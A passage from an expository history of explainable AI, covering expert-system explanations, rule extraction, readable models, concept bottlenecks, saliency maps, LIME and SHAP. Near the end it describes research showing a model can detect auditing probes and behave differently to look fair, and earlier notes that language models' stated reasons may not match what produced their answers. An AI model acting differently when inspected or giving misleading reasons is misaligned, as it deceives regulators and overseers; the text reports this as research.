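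### Fitting the answer to the listener

Marking steps as meant for programmers separates programmers from other users, but those users, such as physicians and students, also differ in what they know. Wallis and Shortliffe (1982) wanted the program, rather than the user, to choose a suitable level of explanation. They report in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* that people seldom used MYCIN's option to choose the size of an explanatory step.

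In their prototype, users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. The builder gives each concept a score for complexity and another for importance. The example is a chain of causes that leads from overactive parathyroid glands to kidney stones:

| Concept | Complexity | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| overactive parathyroid glands | 3 | 8 |
| raised cyclic AMP (a signalling molecule) | 9 | 1 |
| more active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 |
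| bone breakdown | 6 | 3 |
| high blood calcium | 3 | 8 |
| high urinary calcium | 7 | 4 |
| calcium-based stones | 2 | 3 |
| kidney stones | 1 | 6 |

The program always mentions both ends of the chain. In between, it normally includes concepts whose complexity is at the user's level or up to two points above it. A user at level 3 learns that overactive glands cause high blood calcium, which causes stones. A user at level 6 also reads about osteoclasts, bone breakdown and urinary calcium. High blood calcium is too simple for this user under the complexity rule, but the program keeps it because its importance is at least two points above the user's level.

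Both answers accurately summarize the same chain. But the method depends heavily on the builder's scores, and a single rating can't describe a surgeon who knows a lot about kidneys and little about hormones. Wallis and Shortliffe suggest separate ratings for different subjects, which the program would update as the user asks questions.

A program can also start with a poor answer and improve it when the user objects. The Explainable Expert Systems project at the University of Southern California combined this idea with a record of the program's design. Paris complains in *Explainable Expert Systems* that conventional systems produce "one-shot" explanations. They keep no record of how they built an explanation, so they can't offer a different one to a user who didn't understand the first.

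*A Reactive Approach to Explanation* (Moore and Swartout, 1989) describes a system that plans each answer and stores the plan, including the answer's goal and any assumptions the system made while planning it. If the user misunderstands or asks an ambiguous follow-up question, the system can use this record to work out what to clarify.

The project's test program gave advice on code written in Lisp. One of its recommendations was to replace the command `setq` with `setf`. A plain rule could have produced this recommendation, but it would have given the user no reason for it. The project instead stored the general principle that a quality of a program can be improved by making changes that enhance it. It also stored the fact that `setf` is more general than `setq`, which assigns values only to simple variables. The system derived the recommendation from the principle and the fact and kept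 the derivation, so it could explain that the more general command would make the code easier to maintain.

Paris concedes that some Lisp programmers would disagree with this advice, and argues that their disagreement makes it more important to give the reason. A programmer who sees the reason can decide that generality doesn't matter in the code at hand and ignore the advice.

### Explanations that depart from the reasoning

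XPLAIN and its successor recorded extra reasoning so that they could explain it. Other researchers wanted to separate the explanation from the system's reasoning altogether. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, object that existing explanations suit the engineers who maintain a system far better than the people who use it, because they are little more than traces. In an earlier conference paper, *Reconstructive Explanation*, they argue that a good explanation often has to reorganise the line of reasoning substantially and add information to support the result. They treat explanation as a complex problem of its own, which requires knowledge of the subject as well as the trace.

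A reconstructed explanation doesn't have to follow the program's actual steps. It can leave out dead ends, put the strongest evidence first, and cite causes that the program never needed. Clancey's physicians did something similar when they defended a finished diagnosis with a causal argument. A reconstructed account may well be better than a record of the program's actual reasoning for a student who wants to understand the disease, or for a user who wants to know whether a conclusion is medically reasonable.

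The danger is that the explainer may give a good reason for something the program did for a bad one. If a separate explainer with sound medical knowledge were attached to the old Digitalis Advisor, it could justify a reduced dose for a patient with myxedema on the grounds that the disease slows the removal of the drug. The physician would be satisfied, since the medicine is correct. But the program would have reduced the dose because it treated myxedema as a sensitivity, and the maintainer would have one less chance to find out. The same risk exists with language models, whose stated reasons may not be what produced their answers.

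Southwick's survey *Explaining reasoning* (1991) separates these two activities and reviews only explanations of a system's reasoning. Users would need to know which kind they were getting, since a reconstructed explanation can show only that a conclusion is defensible.

### Twenty auditors

By the 1990s researchers had built many kinds of explanation but knew little about their effects. *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* observes that people had assumed since MYCIN that explanations were necessary, without a theoretical basis for using them.

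*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) compared three types of explanation in a laboratory experiment. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing. The system provided traces of its steps, justifications, and accounts of its strategy, a division close to Clancey's. Ye and Johnson examined how the explanations changed the auditors' beliefs about the conclusions, and found that explanations can make advice more acceptable and that justifications were the most effective type.

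This supports Clancey and Swartout's view that a trace leaves out something users care about. Twenty people is a small sample, but they were professionals judging the kind of work they do, so their judgments are better evidence than a questionnaire about what physicians would like.

Acceptance is desirable only when the advice is right, and a change in belief doesn't show whether it was. Suppose a system concludes that a client's customers will pay their debts, and justifies this with a sound accounting principle about customers who have always paid on time. If someone has entered the wrong payment history, the conclusion can be wrong even though the principle is sound. The justification might persuade an auditor who would have become suspicious on seeing the false figure in a trace of the system's steps.

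Ye and Johnson expect their findings to apply in other fields where decisions are matters of judgment, have serious consequences, and are hard to check. A persuasive explanation for bad advice could also do the most harm in those fields, since users have few other ways to discover the mistake.

### The cost of writing it all down

Someone has to supply the additional knowledge. To turn MYCIN's rules into NEOMYCIN's, Clancey's group spent many hours with the original authors working out what each condition was for. He worried that his scheme would turn experts into taxonomists of their own knowledge, and that they might need a lot of help and patience to do this.

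Swartout at first planned to write XPLAIN's design records by hand because he thought automatic programming would be too hard. He came to believe that once a computer has enough knowledge to explain a program properly, having it write the program is not much harder. But his evidence came from major portions of a single advisory program. The part for anticipating toxicity covered only three of the sensitivities he discussed, and he had not yet added the routines for assessing whether the patient was improving or for modelling how the body removes the drug.

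Some of the work could be reused. The principle for anticipating toxicity could apply to other drugs, and the program also used much of the causal model for digitalis to assess signs of poisoning. A new medical field would still need a new model and new principles. Paris calls capturing the complete reasoning behind a system's design "a daunting task", and the Explainable Expert Systems project captured only the parts most useful for explanation.

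Builders could also get good performance without this, as MYCIN had shown. Apart from better explanations, the clearest benefit was that a well-organised system would be easier to change, which mattered most to those who expected to maintain it for years. Tong found in *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System* that almost all commercial expert system shells (ready-made kits for building such programs) had adopted trace-based explanations like MYCIN's. To explain the rules themselves, most shells displayed text that someone had written beforehand.

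## Models learned from data: extracting rules and building readable models, 1990–2026

Developers who fit a model to data don't have to write rules, but they also have no rules to translate into English. MYCIN's trace was useful because each step was a rule with named conditions. A computer can also print every step a neural network takes, but those steps are sums of weighted numbers.

Suppose Anna's bank replaces its points formula with a very small network. It has two inputs, her income I and the amount she requests R, both in tens of thousands of pounds. Two hidden units each add up the inputs with different weights and replace any negative result with zero. The score combines the two units:

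```
unit 1 = max(0, 2I − R − 1)
unit 2 = max(0, I + R − 2)
score  = unit 1 − 1.5 × unit 2 − 1.5
```

The bank lends if the score is above zero. Anna earns £30,000 and wants £10,000, so unit 1 is 4, unit 2 is 2, and her score is

4 − 1.5 × 2 − 1.5 = −0.5.

This trace is complete and faithful, but it would not help her or the loan officer. Unit 2 adds her income to the size of the loan, and that sum has no meaning in banking.

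The trace doesn't show what income does either, because income affects the score through both units. An extra £1,000 a year would raise Anna's score by 0.05. It would raise the score by 0.2 for someone who earns £10,000 and wants £5,000, because unit 2 is at zero for that person. It would lower the score by 0.15 for someone who earns £15,000 and wants £30,000, because unit 1 is at zero. A patient reader can work this out for two units, but not for the thousands or millions in a network that people use in practice.

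### A tree that imitates the network

Some researchers tried to extract rules from trained networks. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), Craven and Shavlik complain that many existing methods worked only on special kinds of network, and that others typically produced too many rules for anyone to understand. Their own program, TREPAN, sends cases to the network, records the outputs, and grows a decision tree to reproduce them, without using the network's weights. A decision tree is a series of questions about a case, in which each answer leads to another question or to a final label.

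TREPAN first has the network label all the training examples. It then looks for the question that best separates the labels, splits the examples by their answers, and repeats this on each branch. An ordinary tree-growing program runs short of examples as the branches get longer, but TREPAN can make up new cases that fit the answers along a branch and have the network label them. It therefore considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing any question. A question can take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?", which keeps the tree short.

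TREPAN scores each branch by multiplying the share of cases that reach it by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree, then extends the branch with the highest score. A branch with 30% of the cases and 20% disagreement scores 0.06, so TREPAN extends it before a branch with 5% of the cases and 50% disagreement, which scores 0.025. In the experiments, the program stopped at 15 questions.

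Craven and Shavlik define the tree's fidelity as the share of test cases on which it agrees with the network. They compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| promoters (DNA that starts gene activity) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
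| protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks. On the protein-coding DNA task, they averaged 10 questions, compared with 155 for C4.5's. Some of TREPAN's questions listed several conditions, but its trees were still much smaller. Craven and Shavlik took small size as a sign that people could understand the trees, but did not test this on readers.

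A fidelity of 94.1% means the tree gives a different answer from the network for about 6 in 100 heart patients. A physician who has only the tree can't tell which patients these are. High fidelity also doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, because a tree can give the same answers as the network but compute them differently.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race could imitate COMPAS closely even if race is not an input to COMPAS. Knowing the inputs would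 not settle whether the scores treat black defendants unfairly.

### Curves a physician can read

The alternative is to fit a readable model in the first place. The points formula that Anna's bank used originally was one: each input added or subtracted points, and anyone could see how many. The generalized additive model (GAM) works the same way but lets the points for each input follow a curve of any shape. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), used a version that also has terms for pairs of inputs:

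g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, such as a patient's probability of dying. The function g converts it to a scale on which effects can be added, which for a probability p is the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The baseline β₀ is the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is the curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a function of two inputs that a reader can view as a coloured map.

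To read a curve, a physician finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis and reads the contribution to the risk score on the vertical axis. In a model that Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia, the age curve is flat at −0.27 up to age 50, reaches zero at about 70 and rises to +0.35 at 86. The baseline risk of death is about 10%, or −2.197 in log odds. If every other term is zero, an 86-year-old has a score of

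−2.197 + 0.35 = −1.847,

which corresponds to a risk of about 14%. For a 40-year-old the same sum gives about 8%.

The pairs capture effects that separate curves can't. The risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest, perhaps because childhood cancers differ from adult ones. The fitting program first found the best single curves, then searched all 1,035 possible pairs for patterns the curves missed and kept 10 of them.

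### Asthma and pneumonia

Caruana and colleagues returned to this problem because of what had happened in the 1990s. A large project had then tested whether learned models could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an additive model in which every curve is a straight line. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.)

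The project also tested a program that learned rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules. According to one rule, patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Physicians know that asthma raises this risk, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their risk of dying fell below that of the general population. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home without the care that had lowered their risk.

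The networks had learned from similar records, so the researchers assumed that the networks had picked up the same asthma pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried that a network might contain other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive care. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too, because they could correct it by changing one weight.

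In 2015, Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model to one of the old data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The original project had missed both of these other patterns. The researchers suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, got care earlier. The odd shape of the heart rate curve led them to discover that the data had no values between 40 and 120, because someone had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

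A physician can correct such a model by deleting a term or redrawing its curve. Accuracy on held-out patients, which some researchers consider sufficient reason to trust a model, would not have exposed the problem. Those patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same care as the training patients, so a model that wrongly favoured asthmatics would have scored well on them, and the corrected model might have scored slightly worse.

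The additive model's curve showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but people who knew about asthma and hospital practice had to supply the reason. Clancey called this support knowledge, and a model learned from data lacks it just as MYCIN did. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the curves as causal. Removing an input and refitting the model changes the curves for related inputs, so removing asthma could move part of the false benefit to another term. They also could not explain a jump in risk at age 86. Physicians might treat patients over 85 differently, or the jump might be an accident of the fitting.

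Models also become harder to read as they grow. In a second study, Caruana and colleagues predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Their model had over 4,000 terms, and nobody would study that many curves, so they sorted the terms by how much each contributed to a particular patient's score. For one patient with a 93% predicted risk, the top reasons included having been in hospital 19 times in the past year. The sorted list explains one prediction faithfully, but there could still be a dangerous pattern in the terms no one has looked at.

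### Rudin's case against black boxes

Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical treatment, organisations should use readable models instead of explaining black boxes. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for people to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. A readable model is its own explanation, so the explanation is necessarily faithful. In her view, imitations like TREPAN's can never be fully faithful, because a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary.

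Her best-known example is a list of three rules that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

```
if age 18–20 and male                     → predict arrest within two years
else if age 21–23 and 2–3 prior offences  → predict arrest
else if more than 3 prior offences        → predict arrest
else                                      → predict no arrest
```

CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimizes the error rate plus a fixed penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of the training cases. The number of possible lists is enormous, but mathematical shortcuts let the program find the best one in under a minute.

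On the Broward County data, the list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. Long forms are also more likely to contain typing errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will have at least one error. The short list is not necessarily fair. It predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those who have never committed an offence. But a defendant's lawyer can see this rule and object to it.

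The comparison is strong evidence against paying for COMPAS. It is weaker evidence about learned models in general, because experts designed COMPAS by hand rather than learning it from data. Rudin thinks COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it.

Rudin has other evidence that readable models lose little accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the results of different methods varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the results helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions more than any change of method did. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. One team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that the black boxes did no better.

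She also gives a reason to expect this. Many different models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well, and she calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee a simple model for any particular problem.

The same argument creates a difficulty for readable models. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that additive models with similar accuracy can have very different curves. Each set of curves faithfully describes its own model, but they can't all be right about the world. Rudin considers this an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them, but a lender could also choose the one that looks most innocent to a regulator.

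Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how well readable models perform. She expects resistance from companies, which can't easily charge for a three-rule model that anyone could copy. Readable models also take more computing and expert time to build, but she argues that the harm from a flawed model outweighs this extra work when people's health or freedom is at stake.

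### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Most of Rudin's evidence concerns tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column a meaningful quantity such as age or income. Comparisons on such data have since become much larger. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 data sets. Two methods were best at predicting quantities: the Explainable Boosting Machine, which is a modern additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula. No method was consistently ahead at predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The test included only readable methods, so it can't show how much accuracy a user loses by avoiding black boxes. Billa and colleagues cite a direct comparison, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026), as strong evidence that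 additive models need not be less accurate.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) also tested black boxes. It used the Elo system from chess to rate 16 models, including the Explainable Boosting Machine, on 51 data sets selected from 1,053. When each model was tuned for its best performance, the four highest-rated were all black boxes: two neural networks and two kinds of boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees.

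But Elo ratings ignore the size of each win, so a model could lose on most data sets by margins that would hardly matter to a hospital or a bank. Together, these results suggest that a good additive model is often competitive on tabular data, though the best black boxes still win more often. This is compatible with Rudin's proposal, which applies only where a readable model does equally well. Someone has to check whether it does for each problem, and her weaker rule would require organisations to do so.

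The loss is largest when the outcome depends on many inputs at once. For example, if a lamp is on whenever an odd number of three switches are up, knowing the positions of one or even two switches doesn't help predict whether it is on. An additive model that includes only single inputs and pairs can therefore do no better than guess. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) identifies interactions among several inputs as the main weakness of additive models.

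Images and language are full of interactions between inputs. One pixel means almost nothing without its neighbours, and the meaning of a word such as "bank" depends on the sentence around it. A model with a separate curve for each pixel would be useless even if the curves were easy to read. Large neural networks are far ahead on image and language tasks, and no readable model comes close to them at writing or translating text.

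### Forcing a network to use named concepts

Rudin accepts that neural networks have a large advantage on images, but argues that designers can make part of a network readable. She describes a network that recognises birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. It adds up the similarities to choose a species. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from.

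Concept bottleneck models use words instead of pictures. The network first estimates which concepts are present in an image, and a simple final layer then chooses the answer from those estimates alone. To identify a barn swallow, for example, it might first detect "yellow legs" and "blue wings". *Concept frustration* (2026) describes a common way to train both parts together, which is to minimise the errors in the final answers plus a weighted penalty for errors in the concepts.

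People usually choose the concepts in advance, and they may choose badly. Language models do too: for one set of skin photographs, a language model suggested "warm to the touch", which no camera can record. In March 2026, MIT News, in *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions*, reported on a method that takes the concepts from a network that has already learned the task. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, describe its four steps:

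1. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the first network's internal numbers from a few active units at a time, separates them into candidate concepts.
2. A language model that can read images looks at pictures that do and don't activate each unit, and gives the unit a name.
3. The language model marks up to about 1,000 pictures per concept to record whether the concept is present.
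4. The researchers train a new concept layer on these labels, followed by a final layer that uses few concepts for each decision.

They compared the result with the original network and with the best earlier concept model they tested. All the concept models were limited so that, on average, five concepts accounted for at least 95% of the total contribution to a class.

| Task | Original network | New method | Best earlier concept model |
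|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| 7 types of skin lesion | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| 1,000 kinds of everyday image | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

The new method recovers much of the accuracy that earlier concept models lost, but it is still 3 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the original network. De Santis told MIT News that a trade-off remains. A 7-point loss is serious when classifying skin lesions, where a wrong answer could delay cancer treatment.

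The explanations can help people find errors. In one case the model wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" in a picture of a skin lesion and diagnosed basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. When the researchers set that concept to zero, the model gave the correct diagnosis. A dermatologist could check the picture for such nests and reject the model's diagnosis.

The names can also be misleading, because a concept layer may pass on information unrelated to its labels, a problem called leakage. De Santis and colleagues demonstrated it by replacing the concepts in an earlier method with random words. The model still came close to the original network's accuracy while using only one or two "concepts" per prediction. The earlier method had looked for each concept only in pictures of the species it belonged to, so detecting the concept was almost the same as detecting the species. Limiting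 the number of concepts reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, and even in the new method random words work much better than chance.

Only the final layer of such a model is readable. The part that determines whether a photograph contains "blue wings" is still a neural network, and it may be responding to the sky behind the bird. The concept model also sometimes gives different answers from the original model. A hospital that uses the concept model for diagnosis gets explanations that are faithful at least to the final step. If the hospital keeps the more accurate original and uses the concept model only to explain it, it has to check, like TREPAN's users, how often the two models agree and whether they agree for the same reasons.

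## Explaining a prediction after it is made, 2013–2026

In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet challenge, a contest in labelling photographs, with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, say the win was pivotal to the rise of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. But Zeiler and Fergus, who reported these error rates in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), wrote that researchers had little insight into why such networks worked so well and could improve them only by trial and error.

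No readable model could match these networks on images, so researchers looked for ways to explain a network's predictions after the fact. Most of their methods are feature attributions, which give each input, such as a pixel, a word or an applicant's income, a number for how much it contributed to the output.

### DARPA's programme

DARPA wanted explanations for the people who would work with such systems in the armed forces. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) presented the plan to researchers who might bid for funding, and a four-year programme began in May 2017. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe two typical users. An intelligence analyst has to decide which recommendations to pursue from software that raises many false alarms. An operator who sends out an autonomous vehicle has to understand how it makes decisions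 in order to use it well on later missions. In *AI, Explain Yourself*, an article in Communications of the ACM, Gunning calls the goal "appropriate trust", meaning that users know when to trust the system and when not to.

In DARPA's program, eleven teams built systems. Some changed neural networks to learn features people could understand, some used more readable kinds of model, and some treated the model as a black box and inferred a simpler one from its inputs and outputs. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation. MYCIN's builders had asked physicians whether they wanted explanations. DARPA planned to measure whether explanations helped, by comparing people who got full explanations with people who got partial ones or none, and with people who used a standard system that could not explain itself.

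DARPA's Matt Turek presented the results in *Explainable AI (XAI)* in July 2021. He reported that 12,700 people had taken part in the studies, most of them without supervision, and that they preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved their work only if the task was hard enough for the help to matter, and were more useful when the AI was wrong. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make people perform worse. Turek doesn't say how large any of these effects were.

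### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a picture that shows which pixels of a photograph most affect a network's score for a label. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, compute it from the gradient, which measures how quickly the score would change if each pixel changed slightly:

1. The network calculates its score for a label, such as "dog".
2. A single backward pass through the network, of the kind that training also uses, gives the gradient for every pixel.
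3. The program drops the minus signs. In a colour photograph, each pixel has three values, and the program keeps the largest.
4. It displays the results as an image, in which bright pixels are the ones with the most influence.

In effect, this replaces the network with a straight-line formula that is accurate only very close to the photograph:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b

Here S is the score, I is the list of pixel values, b is a constant and w is the gradient.

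The same calculation works for the small loan network from the previous section. Anna's score rises by 0.05 for each extra £1,000 of income and falls by 0.25 for each extra £1,000 she requests. A saliency map would therefore show the size of the loan as five times as important as her income.

Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to locate objects in photographs, although they had trained the network only to name them. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner of that year's contest, which had trained for the task. The maps therefore contain information about where objects are. But a network may also use the background to recognise an object, and a map that always outlined the object would hide the background's influence.

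### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) can explain a prediction from any model, because it only needs to run the model and see its outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. To explain the label of a photograph, LIME first divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It makes many copies of the photograph and greys out a random selection of patches in each.
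2. It runs the model on every copy and records the output.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger if the copy is closer to the original.
4. It fits a simple formula that predicts the model's output from the patches still visible, and that uses only a few patches.

The patches that raise the score most in this formula are the explanation. For text, LIME removes words instead of greying out patches.

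Formally, LIME looks for the simple formula g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here f is the model, z is an altered copy, and z′ is the list of patches or words that remain in it. L adds up the squared differences between the model and the formula, each multiplied by the copy's weight π(z). Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues limited the number of words or patches a formula could use and made the penalty infinite for any formula that exceeded the limit.

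The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is a number the user chooses. A copy at distance σ has a weight of about 0.37, and one at twice that distance has about 0.02.

The choice of σ can change the answer. With a small σ, LIME would find the same effects as the gradient, because the loan network behaves like a straight line close to Anna. With a larger σ, LIME would also give weight to applicants who have low incomes and want large loans, and for some of them extra income lowers the score. It would then report a smaller benefit from income than Anna would get.

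Some behaviour doesn't fit LIME's format. For example, if a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", no selection of patches can explain the label.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME was faithful by applying it to models simple enough that the researchers could see which words each prediction used. These models judged whether reviews of books and DVDs were positive, using at most ten words from each review. On average, LIME found more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence for small models, but nobody can run the same check on a large network because nobody knows which parts of the input it used.

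For their best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier. In its 20 training photographs, all the wolves stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so it learned to label an animal a wolf if there was snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Two predictions were wrong: a husky in snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

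| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students may have noticed the snow only because they looked again. The rise from 12 to 25 is probably too large for a second look to explain fully. But most students distrusted the classifier from the start, and snow is easy to recognise as irrelevant, so the experiment doesn't show that LIME would help with a subtler fault.

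### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the people who took part. It treats the model's inputs as the people and the model's output as the proceeds.

Suppose a model estimates someone's risk of illness from two inputs, A and B. It outputs 0.20 if it knows neither, 0.50 if it knows only A, 0.40 if it knows only B, and 0.90 if it knows both. The contribution of A depends on the order in which the model learns the inputs. If A comes first, it raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.50, or by 0.30. If A comes second, it raises the risk from 0.40 to 0.90, or by 0.50. SHAP takes the average:

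A: (0.30 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.40

B: (0.20 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.30

The two shares add up to 0.70, which is the full rise from 0.20 to 0.90.

For any number of inputs M, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only those inputs are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half.

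Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only way to divide the output additively that has three properties. The shares and the starting value must add up to the output. An absent input must get nothing. And if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share must not fall. They also showed that LIME produces Shapley values if it uses one particular set of weights, different from the set Ribeiro and colleagues had chosen.

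In practice SHAP has to approximate. Twenty inputs form over a million sets, so most versions use a sample of them. Most models also can't run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other cases and averages the results. Common versions assume that the inputs are independent, and may therefore run a bank's model on a 19-year-old who has worked for the same employer for 30 years.

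The proof also doesn't establish what the shares can be used for. Removing A from the complete model would lower the predicted risk by 0.50, and adding A as the only input would raise it by 0.30. SHAP gives A the average of these, 0.40, although adding or removing A never changes the model's output by that amount.

### Maps that ignore the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that judging saliency maps by eye, as people mostly had, can be badly misleading. They erased what a network had learned and checked whether its maps changed.

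One test replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. The other trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of those labels. Such a network can only guess on new pictures, so its maps should look very different from those of a properly trained one.

Plain gradient maps changed in both tests, as did those of Grad-CAM, a method that measures the gradient at one of the network's last layers instead of at the pixels. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, failed because its maps stayed the same even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines in a picture without using a network. A developer using guided backpropagation to find a fault would see almost the same map for a working network as for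 a broken one.

Integrated gradients add up the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. When the network was partly randomised, the numbers in the maps changed a great deal, and many changed sign. But the outline of the bird in the test picture was still visible, so a person could easily have mistaken such a map for a sensible explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the results depend on the task. In its tests, the pictures contained more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and the networks learned to name only one of them. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed visibly from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, which shows that it can respond to what a network has learned, at least when there are two objects to choose between. The result gives developers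 little reason to prefer guided backpropagation for ordinary photographs, where the plain gradient passed the original tests.

### Manipulation and disagreement

LIME and SHAP explain a prediction by running the model on altered versions of the case, which often don't look like real cases. Suppose a bank's software rejects real applicants because of their neighbourhood, but detects made-up applicants and scores them on income alone. LIME and SHAP would then mainly describe the income formula, and the bank would appear to be judging people by income. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) showed that such manipulation is possible. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) cites this work as evidence that the two methods can be inconsistent and unstable, and that people can use them to make an unfair model look fair. A regulator therefore can't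 rely on these explanations if the company has a reason to deceive.

Krishna and colleagues studied how explanation methods can disagree even when everyone is honest. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists didn't mind different numbers, because the methods use different scales, but they did mind when methods ranked different inputs highest, or when one showed a bankruptcy counting towards a refusal and another showed it counting against it.

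The researchers turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest is the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common. If each lists five inputs and three appear on both lists, the agreement is 0.6. They applied the measures to six explanation methods, using eight models and four data sets, and found that disagreement was common for every kind of model and data. They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

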